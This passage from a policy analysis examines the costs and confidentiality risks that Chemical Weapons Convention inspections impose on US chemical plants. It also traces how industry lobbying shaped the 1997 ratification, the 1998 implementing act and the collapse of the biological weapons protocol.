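| Figures for | Hourly rate in the statement | Implied hours | Implied hours at the plain wage |
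|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2009 | $46.24, with overhead | 211 | 253 |
| Fiscal 2012 | $51.19, with overhead | 166 | 200 |
| Fiscal 2015 | $52.22, with overhead | 138 | 166 |
| Fiscal 2018 | $47.52, without overhead | 148 | 148 |
| 2025 statement | $56.52, without overhead | 211 | 211 |

These conversions are rough because they treat the whole cost as staff time at a civil servant's wage, and the same money would buy far fewer hours of an outside lawyer's time. Even so, they make 577 hours, enough to occupy 14 people full-time for a week, look much too high for a typical inspection.

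The error has a large effect on the official total because inspections make up 77% of the 15,815 hours that BIS attributes to the CWC rules in 2025. Using the fiscal 2018 figure of 148 hours per inspection would reduce the total to about 6,800 hours. The dollar figures in the 2025 statement are also inconsistent. At BIS's hourly rate, the 12,117 inspection hours would cost about $685,000, but BIS says companies reported inspection costs of $250,488.

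The 2025 average may not be a new measurement. Companies' reported costs fell in each set of figures from fiscal 2009 to fiscal 2018, then apparently rose by almost exactly 70%. Multiplying the fiscal 2018 average of $7,016.94 by 1.7 gives $11,928.80, and the 2025 average is $11,928. A newly measured average would fall within a dollar of such a round multiple only about once in 350 times.

Other numbers in the 2025 statement also appear to come from 2018. The number of filings matches the calendar 2018 count in every category, and the number of inspections matches fiscal 2018. BIS therefore probably scaled up the old average, although it describes the result as based on data reported by industry. It does not mention a multiplier, and wage growth cannot explain a multiplier of 1.7, because the GS-13 rate rose by only 19% between the two statements. The government's hosting cost rose by 35%,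 which is not a round multiple, so it may be a genuine update.

The earlier averages look more reliable. The inspection counts for fiscal 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018 were 21, 19, 14 and 21, and the average cost changed each time, as it would if BIS were using new reports. The repeated count of 21 is probably a coincidence. The best recent measurement is therefore the fiscal 2018 average, about $8,300 in 2025 dollars.

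BIS has reused old numbers elsewhere too. In April 2019, it published a Federal Register notice, *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2019), that listed a burden of 14,813 hours and 779 respondents, the totals from the 2013 statement. The 2019 statement listed 15,817 hours.

It is also unclear how much lost production the averages include. BIS asks companies to report shutdown costs, but in the statements it describes the reported sums as "direct costs". It warns that firms may incur further costs by hosting inspectors when they could be doing profitable work, and says these costs are impossible to quantify.

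Companies reported a total of $101,055 in costs for the 14 inspections in fiscal 2015, less than the $107,000 that one company reported in 2000. They therefore cannot have reported many expensive stoppages. Either plants rarely stopped, stoppages cost little, or companies left the losses out of their reports.

### A budget for one inspection

This illustrative budget breaks down the cost to a UDOC plant of hosting three inspectors for two nine-hour days, with no sampling. The hours are assumptions based on the steps described above. Each hour costs $67.82, which is BIS's 2025 wage plus 20% for overhead.

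| Task | Assumed staff time | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the declaration and gather records | 2 people, 16 hours each | 32 | $2,200 |
| Write the briefing and plan the route | 1 person, 12 hours | 12 | $800 |
| Identify and cover confidential items | 3 people, 4 hours each | 12 | $800 |
| Legal and management review | 2 people, 4 hours each | 8 | $500 |
| Coordinate, escort and present records | 4 people, 18 hours each | 72 | $4,900 |
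| Answer questions in plants and laboratories | 4 managers, 2 hours each | 8 | $500 |
| Review the findings and file the cost report | Several people | 10 | $700 |
| Lunches and copying | – | – | $400 |
| **Total** | | **154** | **$10,800** |

The total is close to the averages that companies reported, so those averages seem plausible for a plant that keeps running. This does not confirm them, because different staffing assumptions could easily halve or double the total. Preparation accounts for about 40% of the cost, so a plant would spend several thousand dollars even if the inspectors finished in one day. Sampling would add perhaps 18 hours of laboratory staff time, or $1,200, and would tie up the laboratory.

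Now suppose the plant stops for one day. If it makes 60 tons a day and sells them at $1,500 a ton, it loses $90,000 of output but saves the feedstock and energy it would have used. If those make up 60% of the price, the net loss is $36,000, and the inspection costs $46,800 in total, more than four times as much as before. Each extra day lost to a slow shutdown or restart would add another $36,000. A plant with spare capacity could make up the output later and might lose very little.

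A small plant would lose much less from a stoppage. If it made one ton a day of a chemical worth $10,000 a ton, a day's stoppage would bring a net loss of $4,000, under the same assumption about savings. Its staff might still spend about $10,800, because they have to prepare the same briefing and accompany the same inspectors. Staff costs therefore matter most at small plants and stoppages at large ones. For a plant in the same business as the 60-ton plant, with a net loss of $600 a ton, a day's stoppage would cost as much as the rest of the inspection once output reached 18 tons a day.

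Inspections seem to stop production only rarely. The American rules for routine inspections do not require a plant to shut down, and they call for the least intrusive methods that work. Inspectors mostly watch, ask questions and read records, all of which they can do while the plant is running. Only one of the first seven companies suspended operations, for its own safety reasons. Plants with similar hazards might have to do the same, but there is no published count of how many have.

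### Monitoring instruments that the OPCW has not used

The OPCW has never used its right to install monitoring instruments at a commercial Schedule 1 facility in the United States, according to the 2025 statement. This is little evidence of what instruments would cost an operator, because there is currently nothing to monitor. No American company declares a facility that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, and none did at the time of the 2016 and 2019 statements.

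If a company started such production, the OPCW would have to justify, buy, install and maintain any instruments, and it would need the operator's consent or a warrant. BIS predicts that the added burden on industry would be negligible because it expects the OPCW to use instruments rarely at these sites. It does not estimate what the space, power and maintenance access would cost a plant that had them.

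## Have inspections cost companies trade secrets or reputation?

Before the CWC took effect, American chemical companies' greatest fear about inspections was losing trade secrets, and opponents of the treaty cited this fear in the Senate's 1997 ratification debate. No company appears to have publicly claimed such a loss since, and the first American companies inspected reported no bad publicity either. This record is reassuring but incomplete, because a company may not notice a theft and has reasons to keep quiet about one. Companies certainly do spend resources on preventing such losses, mostly staff time.

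### What an inspector could learn

A trade secret is information that took some effort or money to produce and is valuable because competitors do not have it. Chemical firms often prefer secrecy to patents, and the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) gave Congress three reasons in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. An improvement to a known process may not qualify for a patent, a published patent can help a rival develop a similar product, and many countries did not protect patents or did not enforce their patent laws. However, the law does not stop a competitor from discovering a trade secret independently.

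The table's first two columns follow the office's analysis. The third draws on the office's advice, Brock's cases and the Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook.

| What inspectors may see | What a rival could learn from it | How a plant can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Container labels and shipping papers | Which raw materials the plant uses, how pure they are and who supplies them | Move the containers or cover the labels |
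| Control-room instruments | The exact temperature and pressure of a process | Switch or log off the screens |
| Residue from a valve or seal | What else the plant makes with the same equipment | Limit the analysis to treaty chemicals |
| Pipes and piping diagrams | How materials flow through the process | Cover the pipes or choose another route |
| Production and sales records | Yields, reaction times and customers | Black out unrelated entries or write a summary |

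Small specialist firms had the most to lose, in the office's view. Such a firm may survive because it runs one type of reaction better or more cheaply than anyone else, and an unusual arrangement of equipment could show a trained visitor how. (An AI developer would have a comparable worry about its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.)

A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested whether an inspector could learn trade secrets. The team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to collect its secrets. By looking at the equipment and auditing records, he worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money. But he had more time and freedom than a real inspector would, because he spent two and a half days solely on this task and his hosts supervised him less closely than the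 other team members.

The office also cited a 1992 survey of industrial espionage. Eight of the 11 chemical companies that responded reported a total of 21 attempts to steal their information. Six of these attempts cost the companies $86.25 million, or about $14.4 million per attempt. Companies that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to respond, and the survey did not include its method for calculating the losses.

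Even so, the office expected inspections to increase the risk only slightly. A spy would have to join the team that visited the right plant, know what to look for and find it while under escort. Hiring or bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier, and the survey linked current or former employees to 37% of the chemical industry's incidents. An inspector who hadn't planned to spy could also come across something valuable and later sell it, or let a secret slip while discussing work with colleagues.

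### What managed access looks like

The companies Brock questioned mostly used simple methods of managed access. Moving barrels and covering pipe labels hid the names of unrelated chemicals, which could have revealed confidential information. Another company covered its procedures manuals. At one plant, staff made sure every control-room screen showed only non-sensitive information before letting the inspectors in.

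Hiding records does not work when inspectors need information from them, so some companies wrote summary sheets instead. UKNA describes another method, "random selective access", in which inspectors might choose one filing cabinet or a few documents, and the plant may edit out unrelated secrets. A small selection can be convincing because the plant does not know what the inspectors will pick.

These measures need little equipment, but they take up the time of people who know the process. Someone has to decide what is secret and go through the raw records before writing a summary sheet. Twelve hours of this work would cost about $800, including overhead.

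Companies can also spend too much on protecting trade secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a piece of tape may hide a gauge as well as a custom-built cover, and that covering a control panel can interfere with production. It suggested that plants making both listed and unlisted chemicals keep separate records for each, which would require a significant initial investment but would probably save money later. Some inspectors might still ask for all the records to check that the separated ones were accurate.

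Hiding too much can also prolong the visit. UKNA warns that plants that routinely use managed access will arouse suspicion and receive more requests for information. If the extra requests occupied four employees for half a day, they would cost about $1,100, more than the covering.

Samples are harder to protect because a residue may contain traces of several products. A plant can limit the tests to treaty chemicals and ask the inspectors to analyze the samples on site. The United States also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad, partly to protect commercial information. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), supporters of the treaty objected that this ban undermines confidence in verification and gives other countries an excuse to do the same.

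### What the law protects

The world chemical industry helped to bring about the treaty's confidentiality annex, which requires the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs, store confidential data securely and share it internally only with people who need it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment plus five years. A production process can stay valuable for longer, so these agreements do not fully protect long-lived secrets.

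The OPCW classifies confidential information as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the US government marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected", and marks business secrets that inspectors see during a visit as either "protected" or "highly protected". The OPCW may pass some confidential information from declarations to other member governments that ask for it. Those governments must protect it at the same level, but more people then have access to it.

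In Britain, officials check at the end of a visit that the inspectors' computer drives have nothing left on them and that no document leaves the site without the plant's consent. Unauthorized disclosure is a crime there, with a few defined exceptions. In the United States, an official who deliberately reveals confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years, and the U.S. Code applies this rule to OPCW staff too. But inspectors have immunity from prosecution, which the OPCW would first have to waive. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a waiver would achieve much unless the inspector was in the custody of a government willing to prosecute.

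Companies also worried about leaks from their own government. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a foreign competitor, can request government records, and some analysts alleged that foreign companies did so systematically through American law and consulting firms. Congress therefore exempted confidential business information collected under the CWC from the Act. The government can still share this information with congressional committees and law enforcement. It can also publish it if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear any objection first.

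BIS automatically treats most of the detailed production figures in Schedule 1, 2 and 3 declarations as confidential, but nothing on the UDOC form. A UDOC producer that considers an entry secret has to say so in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would harm its business.

The treaty provides no compensation for a stolen secret, and companies cannot sue the OPCW. In 1998, Congress let them sue the US government instead. Under the U.S. Code, a company must notify the State Department at least a year before filing a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, and the department uses that year to seek redress by diplomatic and other means. In court, the company must first present a plausible case that an inspector or OPCW official took or revealed its information, and the government must then disprove it.

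This shift in the burden of proof matters because theft is hard to prove. The court must consider, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, so a company can use a rival's similar product as evidence. If the government loses, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped.

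### Has anything leaked?

The first seven companies told Brock that they had adequately protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors. However, he testified only four months after American inspections began. A competitor would need much longer than that to turn a stolen process into a product, so the companies could not yet know whether anyone would use what they had let the inspectors see.

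When BIS (2008) marked the hundredth American industry inspection, it said that companies had reported no loss of confidential information. BIS runs the American side of these inspections, so it is not a neutral judge. But companies do have a formal way to put a complaint on record. The U.S. Code requires the President's annual report on inspections to describe possible espionage and misconduct by inspectors, and to identify anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets. The report goes to six congressional committees, which might also discourage a company from complaining if it wants to keep its loss quiet.

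The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission for such cases, but nobody asked it to settle a dispute in its first 19 years, according to OPCW (2016). The commission was still practicing on mock cases in 2024. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described it as ready to act "if called upon" but did not say whether it had ever had a real case. The commission hears disputes between member states, or between a state and the OPCW's staff, so a company needs its government to take up its complaint. The commission also would not see complaints that the parties settled among themselves.

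Evidence from other countries is more limited but points the same way. UKNA says that Britain receives about ten inspections a year and that most end without incident or unresolved issues, though it does not discuss lost secrets specifically. When states set up the IAEA in 1957, Western Europe and Japan were deeply concerned that nuclear inspections would expose commercial secrets. But by 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, no member country or operator had complained that the agency had compromised a trade secret.

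OPCW inspectors have broken confidentiality in at least one well-known case, although it did not involve a company's secrets. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerned an internal assessment, published on a website in May 2019, of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to Daily Herald (2020), the director-general said that two former inspectors had breached their obligations, and the organization began reviewing its rules. Secrecy agreements do not stop every inspector with a strong motive. The OPCW learned of this leak because the document was public, but someone who stole a production process would pass it on privately, so the theft might go undetected.

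A clean record is less reassuring the more a theft would cost. The average loss per theft in the 1992 survey was $14.4 million. At that figure, one theft in every 1,440 inspections would cost companies as much as the inspections themselves, on which they spend roughly $10,000 each. Adjusting the survey figure for inflation would lower that break-even rate. A hundred inspections without a theft cannot rule out a rate that low. Even if 3% of inspections led to a theft, a hundred inspections would have about a 5% chance of producing none.

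Ruling out a theft rate of one in 1,440 inspections with the same confidence would take about 4,300 inspections without a theft. The OPCW's 2026 budget covers 210 industry inspections a year, and at that rate 4,300 would take about 20 years. The OPCW has existed since 1997, so its worldwide record may be long enough, but only if companies notice thefts and report them.

They might do neither, because a victim cannot easily trace a theft to an inspection. Often the first sign is a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a price too low to cover the cost of developing it. That competitor may have learned the process from an inspector, hired a former employee or done its own research. A public complaint might also worry customers and investors. But American companies have had a good reason to speak up since 1998, when a law made it possible for them to win compensation. Their silence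 is therefore better evidence than silence in countries without such a law. If inspectors had often stolen secrets and companies had realized it, at least one would probably have said so publicly in more than 25 years of American inspections. There may still have been occasional thefts that nobody traced to an inspection.

### Bad publicity

Companies also feared that the public would misunderstand why inspectors were coming. Neighbors might be alarmed to learn that a nearby plant made a chemical usable in a weapon. One industry official told Brock's office that the worst case would be a minor technical error leading to a headline that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection.

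None of the companies Brock's office spoke to reported any bad publicity. Some did not publicize the inspections, including one that had already faced complaints about having a plant near houses and did not want more attention. Others told the community in advance, and one said that hiding the inspection would do more damage than answering people's concerns. Federal agencies accepted either choice. The sample is too small to show which approach works better.

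Inspectors do not pass or fail a plant, but they may record an "uncertainty" if they cannot account for a listed chemical or confirm that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. UKNA says that this is very rare but attracts a lot of attention among the treaty's members, because it suggests that the country is not complying. An uncertainty therefore harms the government's reputation first, so officials have a strong reason to help the plant resolve the problem before the inspectors leave.

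Brock was testifying because Congress was considering similar inspections for biological weapons, which would have affected drug companies. He expected the risk to their reputations to be about the same as for chemical companies. He was less willing to generalize about trade secrets, because that risk would depend on how much companies had to report and how closely inspectors could look. In the drug industry, a single sample of a product can reveal enough to give a competitor an advantage.

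## How did industry lobby over the terms of inspection?

The main American chemical trade association helped draft the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Some smaller firms and conservative groups opposed it, arguing that inspections would be costly and would invite espionage. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997, but the 1998 law implementing it met some of the opponents' demands. Drug companies also supported the CWC, but they opposed routine visits to their own plants under a proposed agreement on biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001.

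### From worry to support

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that arms control treaties had rarely affected private firms before the CWC. That began to change in 1984, when Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the treaty in Geneva. The draft would have let inspectors visit any site at any time, with no right of refusal. The arms-control analyst Amy Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that the proposal shocked other governments, which until then had relied on satellites and spies to check arms agreements.

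The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which had nearly 200 members, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, took part in the talks for close to 20 years. At first it expected that its members would have to give up confidential information. In January 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, one of the industry's leaders on the treaty, told a scientific meeting that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential."

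Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's chief opponent, read this remark aloud at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on April 15, 1997. The CMA's president, Frederick Webber, replied that much of the text had still been unsettled in 1989. He said that negotiators had since added the protections the industry wanted and that Carpenter had become a strong supporter.

Webber said the CMA had helped develop the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and that its top priority had been protecting business information. He cited as results a plant's right to help shape a facility agreement and penalties for inspectors who disclose secrets. Senator Joseph Biden, who led the treaty's supporters on the committee, said the industry had also helped secure thresholds and exemptions that spared many businesses, and helped design the short form that about 90% of the affected companies would file.

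Most of this evidence comes from people who were trying to win a vote and so had a reason to make the treaty look like industry's own work. But Carpenter's change of mind is hard to explain unless the text had improved for industry.

The CMA also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. Members would have to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Carpenter had also told the committee that an effective treaty might lead to looser export controls on the industry's products. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, suggested in September 1996 that the CMA might hope to sell dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called such charges shameful. Under questioning, he agreed that the CMA had joined a coalition backing a bill to reduce export controls, but he said it had never supported removing controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

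### What the trial inspections tested

While the treaty was still a draft, governments held practice inspections to find out how the rules might work. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) analyzed more than 40 of these "national trial inspections" for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*. The trials covered military and commercial sites and were meant to examine different types of inspection and how much effort each would take.

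According to Ross and colleagues, recent cost estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant had assumed anything from three inspectors for three days (9 inspector-days) to ten inspectors for five days (50 inspector-days). The difference depended almost entirely on procedures that negotiators had not yet settled, so a firm that influenced those procedures could influence its own costs.

The trials were also seriously limited because each country used only its own citizens as inspectors. A real team would be international and would need interpreters and more detailed instructions. A plant manager could learn from a trial how much staff time a visit took, but not what it would be like to show a process to people who might work for a foreign competitor.

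In the year before the study, Soviet delegations toured an Akzo plant in Charleston, West Virginia, and DuPont's Chambers Works in New Jersey under a 1989 agreement between the U.S. and Soviet governments.

The CMA held seven full trial inspections at chemical plants to make sure the protections were strong, according to a White House working group's *Industry, business support CWC* (1997). In Remillard's *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), an industry executive said that these trials, along with tests of the record-keeping rules, had not pointed to extensive burdens. He also said that senators always seemed surprised to find a chemical industry representative lobbying for the treaty.

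Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) cited other trials as evidence that inspections could reveal secrets. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms-control official who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described tests in which American scientists took soil and water samples near buildings that made rocket propellant. Although they took no samples inside the buildings, laboratory analysis revealed some key ingredients of classified formulas. The chemist who reported the results acknowledged that many of the techniques would not have been used in a CWC inspection.

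Bailey's evidence from two commercial chemical plants was more relevant, because ordinary inspection methods revealed sensitive information there. At one plant, the scientists could still detect a chemical at least three weeks after production of the batch had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of the process, using samples from outside the buildings and a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, the standard instrument for identifying chemicals in a mixture.

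William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for industry's part in the treaty, answered that the Defense Department had developed procedures to control what the instrument showed inspectors, and that officials would limit access to sensitive areas. Bailey replied that neither measure would stop an inspector who wiped a surface with a handkerchief or collected air in a fake pen. Her tests showed that samples can reveal secrets, but they did not measure how often an inspector would try to steal a sample.

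### The Senate fight

Supporters postponed a vote on the treaty planned for September 1996 because they were unsure of winning, according to the Congressional Research Service. They then faced a deadline, because the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States.

This deadline strengthened the CMA's best argument. The treaty would affect American firms even if the United States did not join, because member countries would restrict trade with them. From April 2000, members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The CMA had estimated in September 1996 that this put about $600 million of annual exports at risk.

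Helms pointed out that the CMA had since lowered its figure for exports to at most $227 million. Webber conceded the error and said the correct estimate was $500 million to $600 million for exports and imports combined. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), by the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC), a research body for Republican senators, put the trade at up to $227 million of exports and up to $426 million of imports. The exports were only 0.38% of all American chemical exports. Critics added that American firms could make the imported chemicals themselves and might even gain from doing so. But this could raise costs for the firms that bought the chemicals.

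Helms also objected that a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the revised export figure, and that most of it went to countries that had not joined the treaty. Those sales would not be at risk, since only members had to stop buying it. Webber did not have the data to answer and promised an analysis, which had not arrived when the hearing record went to print.

Even on Helms's account, the trade at risk was worth more than the cost of complying. Removing half of the $227 million leaves about $113 million in exports, which would earn $5.7 million a year at an assumed profit margin of 5%. By BIS's later estimates, declarations and inspections together take staff time worth less than $1 million a year across the industry.

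Webber also called the figure "the tip of the iceberg." Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members, and he feared other barriers would follow and affect more of the industry's $61 billion in annual exports. His worry was reasonable but speculative, and he gave no estimate of the likely loss.

Firms with less trade to lose could also face inspection. Dixie Chemical of Texas, which employed about 200 people, made no listed chemicals, so a ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals did not directly threaten its sales. But it made unlisted organic chemicals, so it would have to file declarations and might receive inspectors.

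Dixie's vice president, Ralph Johnson, made the most careful case for the smaller firms. He supported the treaty's aims and did not find the paperwork too burdensome, but he was concerned about trade secrets. He explained that makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene can buy or license their technology, and they compete on scale, location and the price of raw materials. A specialty firm like Dixie depends on methods it has developed itself, and an inspector could learn them by watching a reactor.

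Biden called this a legitimate concern. Reinsch said officials would meet the company before an inspection and draw up an agreement keeping inspectors away from whatever the company needed to hide. The Commerce Department planned to prepare such agreements with the firms likely to face routine inspections, but they proved rare in practice.

Donald Rumsfeld, who had run a large drug company, was one of three former defense secretaries who testified against the treaty at a hearing on April 8. He said that large companies have the staff and Washington offices to cope with regulation, and that this advantage can keep smaller competitors out of the market. A fixed cost does weigh more on a small firm, but about $10,000 for a rare visit is unlikely to keep many competitors out.

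A company's size did not reliably predict its position on the treaty. The CMA supported it, and a third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 260 members were typically small businesses, supported it too. One of Sterling Chemicals' leaders signed the CMA board's letter of support, but within two days the company's president sent Helms a letter warning of high costs and lost secrets.

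Some opponents had misunderstood what the treaty required. The refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year reporting substances such as chlorine, ammonia and sulfuric acid, none of which is organic or listed in the treaty. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, said that while the treaty's effects were uncertain he would not go ahead with an expansion that would employ 200 to 300 people. Biden replied that Spears's company would not face routine inspections.

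The treaty's opponents also disputed how many firms it would affect. Helms complained that the government's estimate had fallen from more than 11,200 facilities in 1993 to 6,300 in 1994, 3,000 in 1996 and finally 2,000. He noted that only 668 facilities had told the government they would have obligations, and concluded that officials could not justify lowering their estimates while so many others had not replied. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) put the number of affected companies as high as 8,000. Yet 668 was close to the number of declarations BIS later received in a year.

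### Could a rival country order an inspection?

Critics were most worried about challenge inspections, which could take place at firms that made no chemicals. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, called the treaty a "godsend" for foreign intelligence agencies. Biden and Bailey argued about how easily a country such as Iran could use a challenge inspection to spy on an American company.

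Biden listed the obstacles to using an inspection to spy on a company. The request for an inspection would go to the head of the OPCW and then to its 41-member Executive Council, which could block it by a three-quarters vote. The country making the request could not put its own inspector on the team, so it would have to persuade another country's inspector to spy for it. If the company refused entry, the US government would need a criminal warrant, which a judge would grant only on evidence that a violation was probable.

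Bailey answered that the council was a weak safeguard. The accusing country did not have to submit evidence and could withhold the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors arrived. Blocking the inspection would then take 31 votes. She also doubted that companies would insist on a warrant, because they might fear the publicity. As an example, she described Russian officials who visited an American drug plant and, on leaving, told reporters in Russian that the plant was involved in making biological weapons, though the American press did not pick up the story.

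Bailey was right that the council could do little in 12 hours. The warrant was a much stronger protection for American companies, but it also meant a weaker check on foreign ones. Bailey argued that if American firms could use the Constitution to turn inspectors away, countries such as Iran would find similar grounds for refusing. Biden complained that opponents attacked the treaty for violating constitutional rights, then attacked it again once supporters had protected those rights. Bailey said that both criticisms were true.

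### Where the cost claims came from

Critics' cost estimates for a single inspection ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. The table shows the main figures from the April 15 hearing record.

| Source | Amount | What it covered | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | $10,000–$50,000 | One inspection | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Dixie Chemical | Up to $50,000 | One inspection | Comparison with environmental inspections |
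| Sterling Chemicals | At least $200,000–$300,000 | Preparing for and completing one inspection | Company projection |
| Kevin Kearns, US Business and Industrial Council | $10,000–$500,000 | One company's inspection costs | None |
| Kathleen Bailey | $200,000–$500,000 | Preparing one Defense Department facility | None |

According to the RPC, critics relied on Defense Department figures when they warned that inspections could be expensive for companies. The Defense Department estimate in the hearing record, which Bailey gave, was for preparing the department's own facilities. She mentioned it to show that Congress had not considered the cost of protecting military secrets. She cited no study, but for comparison she said the government had spent about $400,000 preparing its Savannah River nuclear weapons plant for a Russian visit.

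The military estimate may have entered the debate about private firms. Kearns, whose group represented medium-sized companies, gave no source for his range. Its lower end matches the figure that Ultramar attributed to the Office of Technology Assessment, and its upper end matches Bailey's figure for military sites. This could be a coincidence. If it isn't, his upper figure was a poor guide to chemical companies' costs, because ordinary plants have no classified weapons work to protect.

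A figure of $200 million a year was also described in conflicting ways. In the Heritage Foundation's paper, it was the most that the treaty might directly cost American business, or about $26,000 for each of the 7,700 facilities that the paper said might be affected. The publisher Steve Forbes told senators that the new inspection agency might cost taxpayers the same amount. Kearns said that companies and taxpayers together would pay $50 million to $200 million. Unless three separate calculations happened to give the same result, at least two of these descriptions must be wrong.

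Supporters answered, correctly, that neither industry nor anyone else had reliable estimates, and suggested using the average cost of a workplace-safety or environmental inspection instead. That comparison did not necessarily help them, since Johnson had based his $50,000 figure on environmental inspections. The averages that companies later reported were near the bottom of the critics' range, although one of the first seven inspections cost $107,000.

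### What Congress gave industry

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions that the White House had accepted. One required a warrant whenever a company refused entry, and another barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress wrote these protections into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which it passed in October 1998 as part of a spending bill.

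For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. Biden, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about workplace-safety inspections, explained that officials can get one by showing that they chose the site under reasonable general rules, without any evidence that the company has done something wrong. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a probable violation. Routine inspections can therefore go ahead over a company's objection, but a court might reject a challenge inspection based only on an accusation.

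The Act also set the 80% limit for Schedule 3 chemicals in mixtures. In April 1997 Biden had said that the proposed limit was 30%. A plant that makes 100 metric tons of a mixture that is 60% phosphorus trichloride produces 60 tons of the chemical, twice the amount that triggers a declaration. The plant would have to file a declaration under a 30% limit, but it is exempt under the 80% limit.

The Act also created the exemption for waste streams, the right to sue over stolen secrets and the annual report on inspection costs. The report gave Congress the figures that both sides had lacked in 1997, but it did not reduce the costs.

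Smithson described the Act as "spiked with treaty-weakening exemptions." She objected mainly to a clause that lets the President refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. She had warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that the clause contradicted the duty to accept such inspections anywhere, and that other countries would copy it. The Congressional Research Service reported similar criticism, including that the exemption for waste streams was too broad and would rule out an effective way to sample without going deep into a plant.

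The ban on sending samples abroad is harder to judge. Inspectors bring their own instruments, so Smithson expected them to need an outside laboratory only rarely, but those might be the cases that show whether a country has cheated. The ban also protects companies only partly, because it stops the OPCW from exporting a sample openly but would not stop the hidden sampling that Bailey described.

These concessions came partly, and perhaps mainly, from outside the chemical industry. Smithson wrote that the industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the treaty's own inspection rules, and she blamed members of Congress for weakening them. The President's right to refuse an inspection protects national security rather than trade secrets, but the mixture limits and the waste exemption directly reduced what firms had to report.

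The Act's slow passage also delayed inspections of American firms while foreign firms were being inspected. Without the Act, the government could not collect industry's declarations, so inspectors had no declared commercial plants to visit in the United States. By mid-June 1999 they had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants in other countries. Some governments, including Germany's and France's, threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States filed its industry declaration.

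### Why drug companies opposed a similar system

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, and by early 1998 some diplomats were considering the CWC as a model. Drug and biotechnology plants would have been among the main commercial sites affected, because they grow microorganisms in equipment that could also serve a weapons program.

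The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, supported the ban but opposed routine visits. It wanted inspectors to come only after a specific accusation, and only if the treaty's members voted to approve the inspection. Under the CWC, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

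PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization had both supported the CWC in 1997, so PhRMA's position on the biological protocol did not come from a general dislike of arms control. The CWC's routine inspections fell mostly on other companies, while the biological protocol would have focused on drug makers.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States could not support the draft protocol. He said it would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks then collapsed.

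Industry's opposition probably contributed to this decision but is unlikely to have settled it. Protecting business information was one of the stated reasons and matched what PhRMA had asked for. But there were also good reasons, separate from industry's concerns, to doubt that the protocol would work. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and a producer can destroy the evidence quickly, so a few visits to declared plants would reveal little about a secret program. The government also wanted to protect its research on defenses against biological attack, and it would have had this reason to object even if every drug company had supported the protocol.

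The CWC vote suggests that a treaty can pass despite doubts about its effectiveness. Supporters and critics of the treaty generally agreed that inspectors could not detect all secret production of chemical weapons, but 74 senators still voted for it. Industry support made that vote easier, because senators could tell worried constituents that the companies facing inspection wanted the treaty. The biological protocol had no comparable support from industry. But the two cases also differed in which administration was in power and how hard the weapons were to detect, so comparing them cannot isolate industry's influence.

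Trade explains part of the difference between the industries. Chemical firms expected to lose sales if their government stayed out of a treaty that was about to take effect without it. Drug companies faced no such threat, because the biological protocol was still a draft and American opposition was enough to stop it.

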